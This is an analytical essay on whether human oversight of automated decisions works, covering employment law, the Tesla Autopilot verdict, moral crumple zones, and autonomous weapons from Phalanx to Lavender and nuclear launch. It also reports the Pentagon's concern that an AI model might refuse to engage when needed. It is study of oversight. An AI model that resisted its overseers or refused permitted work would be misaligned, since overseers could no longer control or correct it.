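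Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score. The score may therefore still fall under Article 22 even if an employee of the lender signs off on the decision. These rulings make the gap smaller than the wording suggests, but someone first has to suspect that the employee signed without a real review, and then go to court.

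### California's law on firing

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act, a law on automated firing. He had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 because, HR Dive reported, he objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using harmless tools. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, said that "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans", according to his office.

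The final text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies *primarily* on one must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must give the employee written notice that a person reviewed the decision, with contact details for someone who can explain more. In a dispute, once it is proven that the employer used such a system, the employer must show that it complied.

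The weak point is what counts as corroboration, because the reviewer may use the same data as the system. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner has a failing battery and records him as idle for two hours. The software recommends firing him. His manager opens the scanner log, sees two idle hours and confirms the recommendation. She has arguably corroborated it without finding out about the battery.

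Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. A California Legislature analysis describes one that required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", which would have made the manager more likely to talk to the worker. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers also removed a provision letting workers sue. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce the law instead, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a careful review costs $100 of a manager's time and one violation in 20 leads to a penalty, skipping the review saves $100 and risks an average penalty of $25. The state can also seek punitive damages in court, so an employer that skips every review risks more than that.

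| Rule | What the person has to do | What a token signature would look like |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Understand the system and be able to override or stop it | An overseer has an override button but no time to use it |
| AI Act, two-person check | Confirm a match separately before anyone acts | The second checker copies the first one's answer |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Have real influence on the decision, if the employer is to avoid the rule | An employee passes on every score unchanged |
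| California's SB 947 | Corroborate a decision to discipline or dismiss | A manager rereads the system's own log and signs |

The manager's signature is the one most likely to satisfy its rule.

### Dividing the blame

Liability makes somebody pay after the harm. A supervisor is generally liable if she was careless, and her employer usually has to pay for her carelessness at work. The maker is liable if the machine had a defective design or inadequate warnings. If an operator ignores a clear alarm and her excavator breaks a gas pipe, she and her employer will bear most of the blame. If a software fault kept the alarm from sounding, the maker will bear more of it. Many American courts let a jury divide the fault by percentages.

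A Florida jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash involving Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver was supposed to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

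CBT News reports that McGee settled separately with the victims' side. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, and the investor site Fintool puts McGee's share at 67 per cent. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

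The victims' side argued that the car should have had a geofence to prevent Autopilot's use on roads where the driver needed to do more himself, a camera to check that he was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. On this view, a maker that depends on a person's attention has to do something to secure it. Benavides' estate and Angulo also say that the Tesla's driver was misled about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley (2026) in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

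The best case for Tesla is in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups. The groups stress that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance features. They also stress that the victims' side identified no car from 2019 that would have prevented the crash, which matters because Florida law judges a design by the technology of its time. Braking for objects beside the road could also make a car stop needlessly and be hit from behind. If adding one safety feature exposes a carmaker to huge damages for omitting others, the carmaker may leave out the first.

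The point about the accelerator is strong, since a driver who overrides a machine has taken over from it. It is a weaker response to the missing camera, which might have made McGee look up before he reached the intersection. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers also disputes the claim about innovation, arguing that liability gives makers a reason to build safer products. Both effects are possible, and one verdict can't show which is larger.

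Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending. Three state attorneys general have asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

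### Someone to blame

Liability can also give a firm a reason to keep a supervisor who prevents no accidents. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had limited control over it. By taking the blame, the nearest human operator protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

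Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, lost control within minutes. Elish argues that public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation, which had left them unpractised and then suddenly required them to take over.

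Suppose a company's driving system causes accidents that cost $10 million a year. If no person supervises the system, the company pays the full amount. If each customer has to supervise it, and courts put two-thirds of the fault on the customers, the company pays about $3.3 million. The supervisors therefore save the company about $6.7 million a year, even if they never prevent an accident. Even if they took over so clumsily that removing them would halve the accidents, the company would still save money by keeping them, because it would owe $5 million without them and about $3.3 million with them.

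Punitive damages can reverse this incentive. McGee's share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages for Tesla's own conduct. The incentive is also weaker when the supervisor is an employee, because her employer usually pays for her mistakes anyway. It is strongest when she is a customer or works for someone else.

An employee can still take the criminal blame. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but the car's operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but investigators had criticised Uber as well as her.

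Lawmakers can change who takes the blame. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives while an approved self-driving system is in control, and makes a company responsible instead. A new EU product liability directive will cover defective software, including AI, sold from December 2026, and victims will not have to prove that the maker was careless. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. Wilson and colleagues note that it left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave firms a reason to describe their systems as having a "human in the loop" without saying what the human did.

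### Green's critique and humanwashing

The policy scholar Ben Green argues more broadly against rules that require human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, when most of the evidence suggests that people can't.

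Green thinks these rules can therefore do harm. A welfare agency might hesitate to buy software that wrongly accuses many people of fraud. If a caseworker has to approve each accusation, the purchase looks much safer, even if she approves nearly all of them. When the mistakes emerge, the agency can blame the caseworker, and the vendor can say it sold only an advisory tool. Green calls this a loophole that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

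Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The welfare agency could test its oversight by giving caseworkers 200 old files, including 40 false accusations that investigators have since cleared up. If the caseworkers reject only four of the 40, they aren't much of a safeguard, and the agency would have to improve the software, change the caseworkers' job or give up the purchase. This test is much better evidence than a written promise of oversight. The agency would need to repeat it after major updates, and caseworkers who know about it may be more careful than usual. The public vote is harder to apply to private firms, although a regulator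 could review their evidence instead.

Green's claim about people's abilities is a little too sweeping, since the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved results on tasks where they outperformed the system. But a rule that requires a person for every high-risk system will also cover many tasks where the system outperforms people.

Wilson and colleagues extend Green's complaint about laws to advertising and research, using the term "humanwashing." When someone claims that a system has a human in the loop, they suggest asking whether the person helps train the system or takes part in its decisions, what effect the person has, and whether there is evidence of it. If the person takes part in decisions with no evident effect, they consider the claim likely humanwashing. They also want researchers to record how often people override the systems they check.

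### What the rules protect besides accuracy

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this criticism. Someone who loses a job or a loan may need an explanation, a chance to add facts, and a person who can change the decision and answer for it. These are worth having even if a reviewer is no more accurate than the software on average. Without them, the wrongly dismissed warehouse worker would have nobody to tell about his battery, even if the system were more accurate.

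Appeals can also use human attention better than routine checks do. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. Half of the people it wrongs appeal, and so do 2 per cent of everyone else:

- justified appeals: 100 × 0.5 = 50
- other appeals: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

About one appeal in five is justified, while someone checking every decision would find one error in 100. A reviewer who reads only the appeals also has just 248 cases, and in each of them somebody with a strong interest in the result has already pointed out what might be wrong.

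But the 50 people who were wronged and didn't appeal get no help. Some won't know that software was involved, and others don't have time or are afraid of their employer. California's notice tells people about the software, and the state's ban on retaliation should help those who are afraid. A rejected job applicant who hears nothing is worse off, because she has no decision to appeal.

The defence also depends on the reviewer's power to change the result. If her employer judges her by how quickly she closes cases, or expects her to defend the software, she can give the warehouse worker a named contact and a polite explanation, but she can't reverse his dismissal. She could then easily become a moral crumple zone. An outsider could check for this fairly easily by submitting appeals that ought to succeed and counting how many do.

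## Whether military incentives keep a person in the loop

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and someone killed in a mistaken strike cannot appeal, so whether a person stays in the loop on a battlefield depends mostly on what armed forces want from their weapons. Commanders have good reasons both to remove people from decisions to fire and to keep them there, and they have been removing people from some of these decisions for more than 40 years.

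### Weapons that already fire by themselves

The Phalanx is a fast-firing gun that navies mount on warships as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, its radar and software find incoming missiles and fire at them without human approval. This makes it an *autonomous weapon system*. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon defined such a system in 2012 as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

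Navies accept automatic fire because anti-ship missiles are so fast. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. If four arrive together, an officer who had to approve each shot would have two and a half seconds per missile, less than the average driver in a simulator needs to take the wheel. An officer who switches on the automatic mode is in the loop for that decision, but at best on the loop for each burst of fire that follows.

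Targets are also easy for the Phalanx to identify, because very few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at that speed. It can still make mistakes. During the Gulf War in 1991, a Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at decoy strips of metal released by the battleship *Missouri*, and some rounds hit the *Missouri*.

Other weapons find their targets after launch. Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, interviews Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on autonomous weapons in 2023. Horowitz describes a missile that a pilot fires at an enemy radar. Partway through its flight, the missile switches on its sensor, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, even though the radar might be on the roof of a school.

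| Weapon | What a person chooses | What the weapon does next | Can a person still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | When to switch it on | Finds incoming missiles and fires | Yes, if there is time |
| Radar-seeking missile | The radar to attack | Detects a radar and hits it | No |
| Drone that locks on | The vehicle to attack | Follows the vehicle if the radio link fails | Not after the link fails |
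| Tank-hunting munition | The area and the type of target | Searches for a tank and attacks it | Often not |

Horowitz says about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. He also points out that guided weapons of this general kind replaced the area bombing of the Second World War, which killed far more civilians. A ban on every weapon that acts without supervision after launch could therefore prohibit some that reduce civilian deaths.

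### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Its central requirement is that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

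A captain can exercise the required judgment without approving each shot, for example by checking that no friendly aircraft are nearby, switching on the Phalanx for ten minutes and then switching it off. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, so it could be much higher for a drone over a city than for a gun defending a ship. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version of the directive, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

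The directive mainly sets conditions a weapon must meet before the armed forces may use it. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, with exceptions for some systems, including supervised defences such as the Phalanx. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) writes that these procedures aim to ensure that the weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, let someone end their mission and resist enemy manipulation.

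Horowitz told Schneider that separate Pentagon rules, based on the laws of war, govern a person's role in an actual decision to use force. The directive therefore gives less protection than people tend to assume when they cite it as the rule that keeps humans in charge. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so the public also cannot tell what level of judgment officials have accepted as appropriate.

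The 2023 text may not last, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego worried that the short deadline would weaken the testing.

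### Jamming, numbers and staff

The Phalanx shows how the need for speed can push people out of the loop. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected this pressure to matter most wherever opponents have to act fast. In Ukraine, jamming has been at least as important as speed. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. Russian jammers can cut that link in the last kilometre, leaving the pilot unable to see through the camera or steer when accuracy matters most.

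Ukrainian forces have tried several ways around jamming. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long, which jammers cannot affect, although it can be cut. Others have what Horowitz calls last-mile autonomy. If the link fails near the end of the flight, software compares the camera's picture with a library of permitted targets and guides the drone the rest of the way. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that Ukraine's drones are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control.

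It matters whether a drone that loses its link follows a target the pilot chose or chooses one itself. If the pilot picked out a particular tank before the link failed, a person still made the main decision, much as with a guided missile. If the drone looks for any tank after losing the link, the pilot has chosen only the area and the type of target. The same hardware might do either, depending on its software.

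Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Her figures do not come from a controlled trial. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about seven drones per hit without the guidance and fewer than two with it. Even half that gain would give an army short of drones and pilots a strong reason to use the guidance.

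The growing use of drones adds to the pressure to reduce human control. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. If each person can supervise 20 drones, an army flying 1,000 needs 50 people instead of 1,000. But if 100 of those drones find targets in the same minute, each supervisor has two decisions to make on average, with 30 seconds for each.

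Experts quoted in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) expected faster computing and drone swarms to push people into supervisory roles. American plans now assume large numbers of autonomous machines. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the target date for the command is October 2027, and that the Army wants to speed up autonomous artillery and combat vehicles for use by fiscal year 2028.

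These pressures require different amounts of autonomy. Jamming prevents a person from approving a drone's final approach, but the person can still choose the target beforehand. A staff shortage is a reason to give each person more drones, but not necessarily to let the drones fire unsupervised. Only very short decision times make it impossible in principle for a person to approve each shot.

### The Patriot shootdowns

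A weapon that fires at the wrong target may kill its own side, which gives armies a selfish reason to keep people involved. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks.

On 23 March, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working, and the Patriot crew did not yet have the communications gear to check with other units. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

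On 2 April, another Patriot system reported an Iraqi ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not mean to fire yet. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. The missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

A person approved the shot at the Tornado, but the crew had little time and no independent information, so having a person in the loop did not save the aircraft. The crew that hit the F/A-18 had left the machine free to fire and misunderstood what it would do. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and recommended giving them more involvement and control.

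The board also described an extreme base-rate problem. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots faced nine ballistic missile attacks. Even a weapon that passes almost every range test can be dangerous when friendly flights outnumber missiles by that much. If the software had misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, nearly a third of all its missile alarms.

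In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from his experience as a soldier that AI should inform decisions to fire but not make them, at least in close combat on the ground. In 2009 he was leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to approaching enemy fighters. He authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

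His story supports that conclusion less than he suggests, since the judgment that failed was human, and he accepts that software might have spotted a contradiction in the evidence. His comparison of places is more persuasive. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not on a city street, where a figure at a window may be holding a rifle or hanging out laundry. The Patriot cases suggest that the area also needs to be largely free of friendly forces, since the sky over Kuwait was physically simple but full of friendly aircraft.

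### Command, law and escalation

Commanders also want attacks to stop when they order it. Suppose a unit launches a tank-hunting munition at 11.50 and a ceasefire begins at noon. If the weapon can search for half an hour and nobody can recall it, it may attack at 12.15, and the enemy may reasonably treat the attack as a breach of the ceasefire. An operator with a working link to the munition could call it off.

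Gallego warned that if an American autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, the ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could therefore gain by tricking a hastily built weapon into such a mistake. It would look for the weapon's blind spots as the burglar does with a security robot, but an enemy state has far more money and time to find them.

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Horowitz says that American law and treaty obligations in effect require human responsibility for any use of force, including with autonomous weapons. This gives a commander a reason not to use a weapon whose behavior she can't predict. But it doesn't settle how soon before an attack she must decide. If she approves a weapon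 to operate for an hour, the risk to civilians may change between her approval and the attack.

People also slow escalation. If two countries' autonomous patrol boats meet at night and one misclassifies a sudden turn as an attack, both might be firing within seconds, before either government knows anything has happened. A crew that has to ask permission may lose the first exchange, but its government has a chance to find out that the turn was an accident. The delay helps both countries if neither wants a war, though each would prefer the other to wait.

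### Two games

Game theory can show when these reasons are strong enough. Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to keep or remove the person who approves every attack. The invented scores below, with A's first, represent how well each country does, assuming the weapons work reliably without a person.

| Reliable weapons | B keeps people | B removes people |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
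| A removes people | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps people, A scores 8 by removing them and 6 by keeping them. If B removes people, A scores 4 by removing them too and 0 by keeping them. A therefore does better by removing people whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both countries remove people and score 4 each, although each would have scored 6 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

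Now suppose the weapons are unreliable, and that friendly fire, lost allies and accidental clashes cost any country that removes people 3 points.

| Unreliable weapons | B keeps people | B removes people |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| A removes people | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by making the same choice as B. If B keeps people in the loop, A gets 6 by keeping them and 5 by removing them. If B removes them, A gets 1 by removing them and 0 by keeping them. The outcome is stable when both countries keep people or both remove them. This is an assurance game, in which each country is willing to keep people in the loop if it is confident that the other will.

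The result depends on the size of the penalty for unreliability. Before that penalty, country A gains 2 points by removing people if its rival has kept them, and 4 points if its rival has removed them, since slowness hurts most against a fast enemy. If the penalty is below 2, both countries remove people. If it is between 2 and 4, there are two stable outcomes: both countries keep people, or both remove them. If it is above 4, each country does better by keeping people even if its rival does not.

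In the middle range, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With a penalty of 3, A does better to keep people in the loop if it thinks B is less than 50 per cent likely to remove them. A false rumour about B's weapons could push A's estimate above 50 per cent. A would then remove people, which would give B a real reason to do the same.

The two games also call for different agreements. With reliable weapons, each country gains by secretly breaking a promise to keep people in the loop, so the promise needs inspections and penalties. With unreliable weapons, neither gains by breaking it first, and credible information about what the other is doing might be enough to sustain it. That information is hard to get when a software change can remove the person from the loop, as with South Korea's sentry gun.

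The scores include only what the two governments care about. If they give little weight to the deaths of foreign civilians, a weapon can be reliable enough for them and still be terrible for the people living where they use it.

### Telling the games apart

The most useful evidence would come from running the same exercise with and without human approval, with friendly vehicles and civilians among the targets. If the unsupervised weapons win more often and hit few friendly forces, the penalty for removing people is low. If they win more often but regularly hit their own side, the penalty may be high enough to give militaries a lasting incentive to keep people in the loop. A test with only enemy targets would provide almost no evidence about this penalty.

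The Pentagon says it will collect some evidence of this kind. In October 2026 the leaders of its autonomous warfare project wrote that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut," according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The usefulness of that evidence will depend largely on what they count. If a drone's developer gets more funding for each target the drone hits and loses none for each friendly vehicle it hits, the results will make unsupervised weapons look better than they are.

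Commanders' behaviour would also be informative. If drone pilots in Ukraine hand over to the software only when jamming forces them to, they probably still see value in human control. If they hand over while the link is working, because the software aims better or frees them to launch another drone, the first game describes the situation better. An army that returns to closer supervision after an accident, as the Defense Science Board urged after the Patriot shootdowns, treats unreliability as a serious problem.

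Horowitz argues that armed forces have strong reasons to make their weapons reliable, since "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries". That is true of soldiers whose lives depend on a weapon, but the people who develop it may face different pressures. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The office surveyed one official from each of ten military AI projects, out of more than 300. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment.

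Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so "don't know" may have been an honest answer where no plan had been written yet. The staffing figures are more worrying, because the Pentagon office that helps teach its responsible-AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. An organisation that treated unreliability as a serious problem would probably spend more on detecting it.

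The incentive to keep a person in the loop probably differs by weapon. The Phalanx's software is reliable enough, and an incoming missile leaves almost no time for a person to decide, so a navy will use the automatic mode whatever its rivals do. A robot clearing houses in a city has a high chance of killing its own side's soldiers or civilians, and there is often time for a person to decide. Cases between these are the hardest to predict, such as drones over a front line where both armies use similar vehicles.

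### What governments changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used here, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also warns once that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

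The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

A Pentagon official, asked about the revision, told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This can be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes the future. It is harder to reconcile with the Phalanx, which selects and strikes incoming missiles, unless the official meant to exclude older software or defensive fire. The Pentagon can also decide which decisions count as "critical" and therefore need a person.

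British defence officials are also considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Semafor. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." That reasoning fits both games. If the weapons are reliable, Britain would gain by removing people whatever its adversaries did. It would gain from removing people from unreliable weapons only if the official is right about the adversaries, so Britain should want good evidence about them before it changes the rule.

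### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon has also had to decide whether a supplier may insist on a human role. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons.

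After talks broke down, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026, which barred its products from defence contracts. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority accepted the Pentagon's worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge thought Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

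A district court in California had sided with Anthropic in a related case in August. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two courts applied different laws. The law in the California case required a bad motive, which the judge did not find. The appeals court held that the law in its case required only a reasonable concern about risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. That request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argued that the court would probably grant it.

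Anthropic and the Pentagon both worried about reliability, Anthropic because a weapon might fire when it shouldn't and the Pentagon because software might refuse when it was needed. Horowitz told Schneider that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of language models in autonomous weapons, but that the Pentagon was neither using them that way nor talking about it. By his account, the two sides disagreed more about who sets the limits than about weapons.

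The dispute also shows that command authority gives officers a reason to want weapons that wait for orders, but a reason to reject a supplier whose product might not carry out those orders. Trump's June memorandum similarly requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. A supplier's refusal is therefore a weak way to keep a person in the loop, unless every capable supplier refuses or the law requires the same limit.

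### Twenty seconds for each target

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The best-known system to raise this concern is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A sample check had found it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Some officers said that early in the war they spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

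One person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, at 20 seconds each, but would need about six years at 20 minutes each. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people as militants. Checking that a target is male would catch few of those mistakes, because any man wrongly marked would pass.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts had to check independently that each target met the requirements of international law and military orders.

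In both accounts a person approved the attacks, but the accounts differ on what that person did. Abraham had six sources with direct experience, a fairly large number for a secret programme, but outsiders cannot check their claims or the military's. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, what else they looked at and how often they rejected a name would do much to settle the disagreement. A high rejection rate after real investigation would support the military's description.

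If the officers' account is right, the army did not have to rush its analysts. A Phalanx crew has only seconds to act because a missile is coming, but no such threat required an analyst to approve a name in 20 seconds. According to Abraham's sources, their commanders were pressing them for more targets. The army could have kept the same software and given analysts 20 minutes for each name, though it would have carried out fewer strikes. Rules that require human approval but set no minimum time or standard of evidence leave that choice to commanders.

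AI could also help reviewers catch mistakes. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that better-connected systems might, for example, compare a target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. This would help if analysts had time to examine what was flagged.

### Two more years of talks

Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons since 2014, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted governments to start negotiating a binding agreement in 2026, but a week-long conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a commitment to do so. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

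About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one country can stop a decision. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

The leading military powers' opposition to a ban does not show which game they think they are in, because we would expect roughly the same result in either game when countries don't trust one another. If removing people gives a country an advantage whatever the others do, these powers have no reason to accept a ban. Even if they would prefer a world in which everyone keeps people in the loop, each may refuse to be bound without a way to check on the others.

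Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China. That treaty still changed what many armies bought and used. A similar one for autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can recognise a landmine more easily than a software setting.

### Nuclear launch

Several governments have made their clearest promises to keep humans in control when discussing nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Russia has made no equivalent pledge.

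Military incentives to keep a person in the loop are unusually strong for nuclear weapons. An unreliable system could launch by mistake and bring about the destruction of its own country. Speed is also less valuable, because a country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack has landed and does not need software that fires within seconds of a warning. In terms of the games, keeping people is the better choice even if a rival removes them.

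On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. An automatic response system would have treated the warning as real unless its designers had anticipated such a case.

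The pledges aren't legally binding, and other countries cannot easily verify them. The pledge by the United States, Britain and France covers both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the systems that inform it, but the American and Chinese statement mentions only the decision. This omission matters because a president might have ten minutes or less to respond to a warning. If AI systems assess the warning, compare the options and recommend one, the president could be in the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, with full authority to refuse the recommendation but little independent evidence for judging it.

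The Soviet Union built a system for retaliating if an attack killed its leaders. Perimeter, sometimes called the Dead Hand, would check for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. Soviet planners considered making it fully automatic. By most accounts, they chose to have it pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a protected bunker, who would make the final decision.

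## Whether a capable machine can be built to wait for direction

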